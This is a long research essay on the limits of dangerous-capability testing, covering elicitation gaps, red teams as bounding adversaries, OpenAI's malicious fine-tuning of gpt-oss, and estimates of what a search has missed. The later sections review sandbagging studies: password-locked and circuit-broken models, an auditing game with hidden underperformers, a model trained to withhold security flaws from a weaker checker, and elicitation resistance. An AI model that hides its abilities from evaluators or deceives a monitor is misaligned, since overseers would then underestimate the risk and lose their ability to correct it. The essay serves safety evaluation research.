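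OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in reporting higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed a similar effect. ARC Prize still reports the Standard result because it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. For estimating what Astra could do within a budget, the higher and cheaper score is clearly the relevant one.

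FrontierMath Erdős, a separate benchmark from FrontierMath, contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two problems within those limits, and four other models solved none.

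Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold, and reported three more solved problems. The cheapest solutions cost $363, $405 and $617, so the $300 limit would have stopped all of those runs. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at the remaining problems without solving any, and spent more than $220,000 in all, compared with about $20,000 for the official test. Solving five problems instead of two therefore cost about 11 times as much. Getting the extra three for a few hundred dollars each would have required knowing in advance which problems Astra could solve.

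By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least 12 problems that Astra had failed to solve were therefore solved within about two months. The 17 include problems solved by other models and by people, so the total doesn't measure how much Epoch AI's tests of Astra missed.

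### Turning past gaps into a margin

Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers have to guard against more than a model has demonstrated, but can't be certain how much more. Extrapolating from past gaps between small-budget and large-budget results can give too low an estimate. Suppose a tester regards an 80% time horizon of 13 hours on cyber tasks as dangerous, but can use only 2.5 million tokens per task. One recent model in AISI's study had a horizon of about 40 minutes at that budget and about 4 hours at 50 million tokens, a factor of six. If she measures a horizon of 2 hours at the frontier and multiplies by six, she gets 12 hours and concludes that the frontier is just below the dangerous level. AISI's estimate for the frontier at 50 million tokens was 14 hours, which is above that level.

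The margin was only slightly too small. AISI's figures are approximate, so the factors of six and seven may not differ. A more cautious tester who had doubled her factor would have allowed for 24 hours. But this was a favourable case, because both estimates used the same tasks and the same increase in budget.

The same method does worse when the scaffold changes. Before Astra came out, a tester could have known from OpenAI's work that better settings had raised Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 points. Adding 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives 87.7%, well short of the 99.9% that Astra reached. If she had multiplied by Sol's factor of 2.9 instead, she would have got 181%, which rules out nothing on a test that ends at 100%. (Sol played the public games and Astra played a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so the comparison is only approximate.)

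Past gaps also don't account for kinds of route that nobody had tried when the gaps were measured. In the Naptime case, repeating Meta's prompt 20 times raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 18 points, but a margin of that size would have been far too small to cover what the scaffold added. McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget and the number of answers but used only one scaffold, and they didn't ask any model to write a separate program or train another model to do the task. Their gaps are therefore little evidence about those routes.

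The method has a more general problem. Let m be the score on the first test, b the better score that someone later got from the same model, and C the model's ceiling within the budget. The recorded gap is b − m, but a safe margin has to be at least C − m. Since b is a lower bound on C, the recorded gap can't be larger than the margin the tester needs. Collecting more past gaps doesn't cancel this error, because it always goes in the same direction. To measure the error, a tester would need tasks on which she already knew the model's ceiling.

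Newer models usually gain more from a longer run, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the frontier time horizon rose about 60% faster from model to model when AISI allowed them 50 million tokens than when it allowed 2.5 million. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, however, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the same budget into ten separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly worse that way than with one long run.

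I think past gaps are still useful for rejecting a margin as too small. If AISI has already seen a sevenfold increase from a larger token budget, a developer who allows for only a threefold increase on the same kind of task would need to explain why. A tenfold allowance is easier to defend, but past gaps don't establish that it is enough.

### When the curve goes flat

A tester might hope to avoid margins by raising the budget until the score stops rising. A score that stays flat over a wide range of budgets is good evidence that more tokens of the same kind won't help the same model in the same scaffold, and it helps distinguish a model that is stuck from one that ran out of budget. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which testers would find by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve are still getting harder as its budget grows.

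HealthBench has the flattest curves in McFadyen and colleagues' study, but even there the results depended heavily on how the tokens were used. They counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median for the benchmark. With ten million tokens in a single run, the models succeeded on 50% of the tasks. When ten shorter runs shared the ten million tokens, 78% of the tasks had at least one successful run. A builder with a good way to pick the best of the ten answers could have done much better than the flat curve suggests.

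The models also left most of the budget unspent. To save money, the study ended a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended this way before using up its ten million tokens. So the curve doesn't show what the models would have done if they had been pushed to try a different approach.

A curve can be flat or rising depending on what the tester plots. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a plot of completed attacks would have stayed at zero up to that budget. A plot of steps completed would have shown progress at much smaller budgets, but a tester can only make one if she knows what the steps are.

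Testers also have reasons to stop before a curve goes flat. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes appear, and eventually rises again as the model spends more on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular recommend looking for the lowest point, which is sensible for a tester with many tasks and limited money. An attacker who needs only one success, and would gain a great deal from it, may be willing to spend far beyond that point.

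## Can an expert red team stand in for every possible builder?

A tester who can't search every route might still search better than the people she is worried about. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a developer can replace the feared builder with a bounding adversary, a tester at least as dangerous as the person or model it stands in for. If the bounding adversary fails, that person or model should fail too.

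Let T be the best score the red team reached and F the best score the feared builder would reach. The argument is then:

1. T ≥ F, because the red team is at least as good at this as the builder.
2. T < τ, because the red team failed to reach the pass mark.
3. Therefore F < τ.

This is a weaker requirement than an upper bound on the ceiling C(B), because it ignores routes that the builder would never find. The first step is a judgement about people, and the second is a measurement. For human builders, Redwood Research says the judgement comes down to comparing labour and skills. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled than they are.

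### What the comparison has to cover

A red team has to outmatch all potential attackers combined, because a weaker searcher can get lucky. Suppose the team has a 60% chance of finding a working route and a single attacker has a 5% chance. If 100 such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

A red team also needs the right skills. Machine-learning engineers know how to get a better score out of a model, but they may not recognise a promising laboratory method in its output. Someone who has spent ten years on one narrow problem could outdo a large team of generalists on it.

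Computing power and access are easier to compare. The developer can simply give the red team more of both than the attacker could get.

Redwood Research points out that when outsiders publish a better scaffold or fine-tuning method, the red team can read about it as easily as a lone attacker can. The red team therefore doesn't have to be more inventive than every researcher in the world. This argument covers attackers who depend on published methods, but not those who have unpublished methods of their own.

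The red team also has to try hard. Many of the agents in Rank and colleagues' study stopped long before their ten hours were up, and people can do the same. A red team may have a dozen dangers to cover in the weeks before a release, while an attacker can work on one for years. The red team's employer usually hopes it will find nothing. The team also can't attack a real hospital or make a real pathogen, so it has to practise on proxy tasks, while an attacker finds out what works in reality.

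### Which builders a red team can outmatch

The argument is strongest for lone attackers, who have little money, few colleagues and no secret methods. It is weak for states, because a large state can employ more specialists than an AI company's red team, keep its methods secret and work for years. It may also be able to steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and then run or modify the model itself.

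Once a developer publishes the weights, the whole research community can work on the model. Redwood Research says a developer "probably cannot produce a bounding adversary" for that community. Most of these researchers mean no harm, but a lone attacker can download what they publish and use methods that didn't exist when the red team did its work. A comparison that was sound at release may therefore not stay sound.

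Redwood Research proposes dividing time into periods. The developer tests the model under conditions at least as favourable to attackers as the current ones, and repeats the test as methods improve. If the developer tests every three months and someone publishes a much better scaffold two weeks after a test, attackers have about eleven weeks to use it before the next test. Each test therefore needs a safety margin large enough to cover one period of progress.

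Retesting helps only while the developer controls the weights. If a new test shows that a model on the developer's own servers has become dangerous, the developer can restrict it or switch it off. Once the weights have been stolen or published, a new test can still reveal the danger, but the developer can't remove it. A test before an open release therefore has to cover every method that anyone will invent for as long as people might use the model.

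Redwood Research argues that a model acting on its own is harder to bound than a person because it may succeed with strategies that people wouldn't think of. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants. A model might also recognise the owner of an anonymous account from their writing style, which a tester in a hurry would probably miss. A developer could add a copy of the model to the red team so that the team can also use the model's ideas, but this would fail if the copy underperformed on purpose.

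### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. Anyone could retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests, so tests of how often they refused would have shown little about the risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI retrained the larger model before release to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which the paper calls malicious fine-tuning.

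The red team assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker has neither the expertise nor the computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The team had OpenAI's best internal training methods and some unpublished data, so it was well ahead of most attackers.

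The assumption about training from scratch depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At $3 an hour, about the rental price in Rank and colleagues' study, that comes to $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to the cost, but an attacker at the top of the assumed range could pay for the final run.

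For both fields, the team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included public and private biology questions, as well as laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could therefore infer that it was probably below High too.

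The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on these, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. The model card describes a wider SecureBio assessment, including manual red teaming, and rates the retrained model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

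For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. According to the model card, the new score was 3 percentage points below o3's. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not make dangerous biology much easier for people who use open models, because on most tests some existing open model already came close to the retrained model. Wallace and colleagues tested those existing models without retraining them, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with them. They also warn against judging each release only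 by how much it adds, since a series of small steps could still reach a dangerous level.

### What the team tried only briefly

The study covers one route in depth, further reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues also "briefly investigate" supervised fine-tuning and scaffolding in cybersecurity. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by an earlier version of o3, and they built a scaffold in which the model proposed several next actions at each step and picked the best. They also looked at what repeated attempts would add, and report that none of these methods raised the score by more than four percentage points.

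They did, however, estimate what a much larger number of attempts could do. They fitted the success rate after k attempts with the formula

success(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt, and α allows for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. By this estimate, gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. Wallace and colleagues think that so many attempts would put off an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be feasible for one who is searching public source code for flaws.

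Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon, and had little to do with security itself. The Naptime scaffold had helped GPT-4 Turbo so much that scaffolding deserved more than a brief trial. Three outside reviewers, METR (an organisation that tests AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, had made a total of 22 recommendations to OpenAI. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. One of the three urgent ones it turned down was to use a better scaffold in all the tests, from which OpenAI expected little gain.

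Wallace and colleagues name other steps that might have raised the scores, such as combining gpt-oss with other models, adding specialised security software, and restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The methods they describe also don't include having gpt-oss train a second, specialised model. The model card says the biology tests were meant to probe the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but that the capture-the-flag scores "likely represent lower bounds".

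The study is good evidence that a lone attacker using the methods of mid-2025 could not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3. It is much weaker evidence about someone who downloads the same weights two years later, because that person can use stronger models to write the training data and can follow procedures such as *TrainExplorer*, which the red team could not have read about in 2025.

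### Estimating what a search has missed

A red team's records can give some idea of how much it missed, which comparing staff and budgets doesn't show. Suppose a team makes 200 attempts and sorts them by route. If six routes appear exactly once, the chance that the next attempt finds a new route is about 6/200, or 3%. This is the Good–Turing estimate. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes.

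The estimate works because routes seen only once are similar to routes that narrowly failed to appear. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of taking a particular route. The chance that this route appears exactly once in n attempts is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the first n − 1 attempts miss the route and attempt n finds it. Adding this up over all routes shows that the number of routes seen exactly once, divided by n, equals on average the chance that attempt n finds a new route. The tester doesn't need to know how many routes exist or how likely each one is.

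The estimate can be far off when the counts are small. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), a paper on knowledge that language models have but don't show in tests, warns that the estimate has extremely high variance. A team that saw six routes exactly once each could by chance have seen three or ten instead, which would have made its estimate 1.5% or 5%.

If a red team has found no working route and counts only successes, its estimate is 0/200, or zero, no matter what it has missed. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, addresses the same problem in fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. He describes a company whose fuzzer helped to certify the security of medical devices. The certification rules set no standard for how much fuzzing was enough, and the staff decided mostly from experience.

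Böhme solves this by counting all the program's behaviours, such as which parts of the code each input reaches. A bug that nobody has seen is a new behaviour, so the chance of finding one can't be higher than the chance of finding any new behaviour. A red team could do the same by counting every approach it tries, whether or not it works. If a familiar approach worked for the first time, that would count as a new kind of result.

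Böhme also gives formulas for estimating what further searching would find. Suppose that, besides the six routes seen once, the team saw three routes exactly twice. An estimated 6² / (2 × 3) = 6 routes are then still unfound. Another 200 attempts would find about four of them, after which the chance of finding a new route on the next attempt would be about 1%.

The estimate can fail when one attempt reveals many new things at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme (2025), *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, the hundredth run of a program enters a part of the code that no earlier run had reached. More than a thousand pieces of code have then appeared exactly once, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain code seen only once. There are three such runs, so the estimate is 3%. A red team whose attempts each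 combine several tricks would need the same correction.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the idea to AI systems. Their method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session produces a kind of failure not seen before. A tester can check this bound after every session and stop as soon as it looks good. If she did this with an ordinary bound, she would tend to stop on a lucky result. In experiments using about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

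Li and colleagues sample ordinary use rather than attacks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also uses the Good–Turing estimate to work out what further draws from the same sampling process could add. No published work seems to apply the estimate to an AI red team's records.

### A searcher who looks elsewhere

With a red team, the estimate would depend on the team's habits. If its members never repeat an approach, each of the 200 routes appears once and the estimate is 100%, but if they spend the whole time refining one idea, it is close to zero. The theory assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, but people learn from their failures and change what they try.

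Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the next attempt by the same team working in the same way. Suppose all 200 of the team's attempts used prompts and scaffolds, and a new searcher uses half her attempts to train a separate model. The chance that her first attempt takes a new route is at least 50%, but the estimate from the team's records is still 3%. Similarly, some agents in Rank and colleagues' study never tried reinforcement learning, and their records, however long, would have contained no sign that the Claude agents would use it.

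Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between the tasks in the test and those in real use, but only if the tester knows the difference exactly. The method multiplies each new failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is how often task x comes up in real use and Q(x) is how often it comes up in the test. Tasks that are rarer in the test than in real use therefore count for more, and the ratio has to stay below a fixed limit. If an attacker might try something that the red team never tries, Q(x) is zero and the ratio has no limit. More testing of the same kind doesn't help, and nobody knows P(x) for attackers.

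A developer can learn a little more by hiring a second red team with a different background and not showing it the first team's records. If the second team tries 20 routes and 8 of them are new to the first team, the first team's estimate of 3% clearly didn't apply to the second. If the second team finds nothing new, that is somewhat reassuring, but two teams that have read the same papers may well overlook the same route.

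## How can a search method be checked against a known answer?

To measure how much a red team or other search method misses, testers need a model whose real ability they already know. Researchers therefore hide an ability in a model and see how much of it they can recover without the key that unlocks it.

Much of this work is about sandbagging, which threatens an upper bound differently from clumsy testing. A clumsy tester probably misses some ability on harmless tasks too, so her results there are evidence of how much she misses on dangerous ones. A sandbagging model could perform normally on everything except the dangerous task. Redwood Research points out that the model faces a difficult balance, because underperforming on a few tasks makes the dip easier to notice, while underperforming on many makes ordinary training more likely to remove the habit. But people notice a dip only where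 they can predict how well the model should do.

Hidden abilities can also arise by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, give the example of a developer who tries to make a model forget something dangerous but only hides it.

### Locking an ability behind a password

A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a secret password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced such models for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exams and explaining mistakes in code. For programming, they worked as follows:

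1. They took a strong model, DeepSeek Coder with 7 billion parameters, and a weak one, Pythia with 1 billion.
2. They fine-tuned both on programming problems, so that even the weak model made a real attempt, and collected their answers.
3. They trained the strong model on both sets of answers. It learned to give the strong answer when the password was in the prompt, and the weak answer when it wasn't.
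4. They tried to restore the strong answers by further training, without using the password.

The score with the password serves as the known answer. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express recovery as a fraction of the hidden performance:

R = (e − m) / (p − m)

Here m is the locked model's score, e is its score after elicitation, and p is its score with the password. If a model scores 20 without the password and 80 with it, and elicitation raises the locked model's score to 74, the tester has recovered 54 of the 60 hidden points, or 90%.

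Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good demonstration to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. They needed a few hundred for the multiple-choice exams, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but fell short of its own score with the password, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

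Without demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This took 32,000 graded answers, whereas a single demonstration had often been enough. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

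### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the exercise as a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were Cedar and Oak, both built from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Cedar imitated a model with 8 billion parameters on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises. The red team gave some of the five models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

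The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged one model out of five correctly. It said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It also gave a 95% chance that Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing. Cedar imitated the weaker model imperfectly, but came close enough to the imitation in Mahran's theorem to fool people who saw only its behaviour.

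With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but it stopped suspecting Oak. The team had run out of time to train Oak on the exercises where Oak underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues did this after the game, a single demonstration restored Oak's performance.

Training also improved some of the harmless models, by 10 percentage points in one case, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer making an inability argument may not need to know whether it had been, if training removes any underperformance and the model still falls well short of the pass mark.

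The developer still needs demonstrations of the right task. Training Cedar on one kind of task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its capture-the-flag score. This is a problem for dangerous tasks, where good demonstrations may be hard to obtain or unsafe to make.

Oak's results also show that the "known" answer can be too low. The password raised its capture-the-flag score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, roughly 270% of the password's gain. The score with the password is therefore another lower bound on what the model can do.

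Part of such an increase may come from teaching the model something new. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. But a builder can also teach the model, so a claim about what someone could build has to allow for new learning as well as existing ability.

### The same method on a different lock

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden abilities without training the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, h. Le and colleagues compared these numbers when a model was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, and found the direction, v, in which they differed. They then changed the numbers while the model was running:

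h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

The method replaces the model's current value along v with t*, the value it has when answering honestly. On eleven password-locked models, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on science questions, while fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%.

A direction found with school science questions also restored hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, but the method didn't transfer to a different way of hiding knowledge. Le and colleagues found a direction in a model prompted to answer badly, applied it to a password-locked model, and recovered about 0%.

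Le and colleagues also tested circuit-broken models, which are trained further to disrupt their internal activity whenever the password is missing. None of the methods, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the models still showed the ability when given the password. Le and colleagues report that *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities where simpler ways of steering a model's internal activity failed. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter's group, the new method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but 35% when they let the model write freely and required coherent text.

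Tan and colleagues found a similar split in 48 test models with four kinds of lock. Changing a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models made to underperform by a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models. A different method, which reuses what the model computes when it processes the password, also worked on the circuit-broken models. The exact wording of the password mattered little, but a tester may have no password to start from for a real sandbagging model.

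Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that if a few prompts are enough to reveal a test model's secret, a method's success on it is weak evidence of how the method would do on a more capable model. They built a test model whose secret is harder to extract. Its job was to find security flaws in short pieces of code, and it withheld the flaws that a weaker model checking its work would probably miss. The table gives the percentage of these hard flaws that each model reported.

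| Test model | Simple request | Ten rounds of prompting | Training on unrelated chat | Training on a weaker model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, hiding nothing | 71.2 | 76.5 | 32.0 | 23.5 |
| Password-locked | 0.7 | 39.2 | 31.4 | 61.4 |
| Told by its prompt to withhold | 0.0 | 31.4 | 52.9 | 32.0 |
| Resistant model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

In its private reasoning, the resistant model still named the flaws about as often as the original model did, so it hadn't lost the ability to find them.

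The top row complicates the comparison because training on unrelated chat also damaged the original model, which had no password lock. The share of hard flaws it reported fell from 71.2% to 32.0%. After the same training, the password-locked model reported 31.4%. This is a recovery of about 44% if the known answer is 71.2%, but an almost complete recovery if it is 32.0%.

With six times as much training on unrelated chat, the resistant model still reported at most 14% of the hard flaws. With eight times as much it reported 40%, and with more than that its answers became incoherent. A tester who stopped at six times would have missed the recovery. Finke and colleagues also expect that stronger methods, such as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, might work.

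### From twenty test models to a new one

Suppose a method has recovered at least 90% of the hidden ability in each of twenty test models. A new model scores 20 out of 100 before the tester applies the method and 38 afterwards, and the pass mark is 75. Rearranging the recovery formula gives the new model's full score:

p = m + (e − m) / R

With R = 0.9, this is 20 + 18/0.9 = 40. If the method works at least as well on the new model as on the other twenty, the full score is at most 40, far below the pass mark.

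The tester's conclusion holds even if R is well below 90%, because the full score reaches 75 only if R is as low as 18/55, or about 33%. The conclusion would not hold at a recovery of 19%, the most that Le and colleagues got from their circuit-broken models. The formula would then give 115, which is above the maximum score.

If the new model were a random draw from the same population as the twenty, she could be 95% confident that the method would fall short of 90% recovery in at most about 14% of such models. But researchers made the twenty and the new model came from somewhere else, so this bound may not hold for it. If all twenty had the same kind of lock, they are also closer to one example than to twenty as evidence about a model that hides its ability in another way.

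The problem is worst when the method produces no improvement. If the new model scores 20 both before and after, the formula gives a full score of 20 for any R above zero, which looks reassuring. A method that doesn't work on this model would give the same result. The tester can then judge whether there was nothing to find only by how closely the new model resembles the twenty test models.

### Abilities that nobody can plant

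Redwood Research gives three reasons why test models might not resemble a model that came to sandbag by itself. One is that developers built every test model to underperform, and a model that wasn't built to might do so differently. Le and colleagues also say that nobody knows whether their method would work on naturally occurring sandbagging.

A model might also underperform on the check itself. Suppose a developer worries that a model could interfere with its own training to keep an ability hidden. To test for this, the developer first has to get the model to show that it can interfere, and the model could hide that ability too.

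Researchers can check recovery only up to a level of performance they have already seen. Redwood Research imagines a model that can keep learning from its work for a month, but whose developers have no way to train it to display this ability. The developers couldn't measure the full ability, so they couldn't build a test model that hides a known amount of it.

Redwood Research also answers the worry about artificial hiding by arguing that "don't underperform" is a simple rule, so a few training examples that punish underperformance should be enough to teach it, whatever caused the underperformance. If training restores hidden abilities across many different kinds of test model, that supports the general account, and each test model need not resemble the real case so closely.

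The evidence for this account is decent where testers have good demonstrations. Fine-tuning worked on password-locked models of many sizes, on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, and on Oak, which underperformed narrowly. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) shows that researchers can train some models to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, though supervised fine-tuning quickly restored the hidden abilities. The circuit-broken models are a clear exception. Their designers built them to resist elicitation, so they may be harder to elicit than anything that arises by accident, but a model that sandbags on purpose might also be hard to elicit.

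Even if a method recovers all of a model's hidden ability, this checks the method on only some of the ways the model could build something. Greenblatt and colleagues designed password-locked models to test whether a method finds abilities that the right prompt could bring out. They warn that tests on such models may reveal little about what a model could do with tools or further training. A method could therefore recover all the hidden performance on a programming test and still fail to find the best scaffold or to show how well the model could train another model.

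## When does one scarce resource rule out every route?

Red teams and recovery tests examine only some routes, but it is occasionally possible to rule out every route without examining any. For example, 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Counting the colours proves this without trying any of the enormous number of arrangements. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of that colour remain and 32 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of the scarcer colour, and there are only 30.

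A bottleneck argument applies the same reasoning to a building project. Let q(r) be the amount of some resource that route r uses, b the amount in the budget, and τ the pass mark. The argument is then:

1. Every route that scores τ or more uses at least c units of the resource, so q(r) ≥ c.
2. The budget holds only b units, and b < c.
3. Therefore no route within the budget scores τ or more.

If both premises are true, this argument gives an upper bound that covers even routes nobody has thought of. The second premise can usually be checked by reading the budget. The first is a claim about every successful route, so failed tests couldn't support it. The argument is therefore useful only if there is a reason to believe the first premise that doesn't depend on listing the routes, such as the shape of a domino in the domino example.

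### Paths through a network

A project can be modeled as a network in which each point is a stage, such as having enough training data, and each line is the work that leads from one stage to another. A route is a path from the starting materials to the finished product, and a bottleneck is a point that every route crosses. A builder without the resources to reach a bottleneck can't finish the product, however many paths lead to and from that point.

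Suppose someone wants a program that translates a language with few speakers. She could train a small model, give a large model a dictionary, or write grammar rules by hand. All three routes seem to need some material in the language, so all three look impossible if no recordings or texts exist and none of the speakers will help. The project might still succeed if the language has a well-documented close relative, because a program built for the relative might translate well enough to pass without that material.

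In many networks, no single intermediate point is a bottleneck that every path passes through. If no line connects the start directly to the finish either, Menger's theorem in graph theory implies that two paths share no intermediate point, so blocking the builder takes at least two shortages. The argument still works if every path passes through at least one point in a set, but someone has to show that the budget falls short at every point in that set.

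New lines in the network can remove a bottleneck but never create one, because they only add paths. A new tool, a published method or a more capable model can each add a line, so a bottleneck argument that was sound last year may no longer be sound.

### Reasons to believe "every route"

Physical law is the strongest reason one scarce resource can rule out every route. A program on a server 6,000 kilometres away can't answer in less than 40 milliseconds, however it is written, because light takes that long to get there and back. But physical limits are often too generous to be useful. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip that draws 700 watts for ten hours uses about 2.5 × 10⁷ joules, which by this limit is enough to erase nearly 10²⁸ bits. In that time the chip performs fewer than 10²⁰ operations. Even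 if every operation erased 200 bits, the limit would still allow a machine more than a million times as efficient, so an argument from energy alone would rule out very little.

The definition of the target can rule out routes with just as much certainty. If the target is a program that works without an internet connection, no successful route can rely on live web searches. But the builder may not care about the definition. For example, even if nobody can train a certain model within a budget, someone may still be able to get that model without training it.

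More often, people point to the smallest amount of the resource that anyone has succeeded with so far. This amount, ĉ, is at least c*, the least that any possible route needs, because a route that worked used ĉ. Ruling out every route requires showing that the budget b is less than c*, but the record shows only that b < ĉ. Recorded elicitation gaps have the same problem.

A large shortfall partly makes up for this. A modest improvement could defeat the argument if the least demanding known route needs twice the budget, but if that route needs a million times the budget, someone would have to find one that needs a millionth as much.

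Experts' lists are the weakest of these reasons. An expert can check whether each known route needs the resource, but can't check unknown routes. Experts can also be wrong about which known step is hard, as happened in a laboratory trial described below.

### Ten hours on one chip against GPT-4

Consider the claim that nobody can train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 from scratch with ten hours on one H100, the budget in Rank and colleagues' study. At its best, the chip performs about 10¹⁵ of the operations used in training every second. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the budget is

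10¹⁵ × 36,000 = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-4 took to train. A common outside estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 560,000 times the budget. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of a chip's top speed, which would raise that factor to about 1.4 million.

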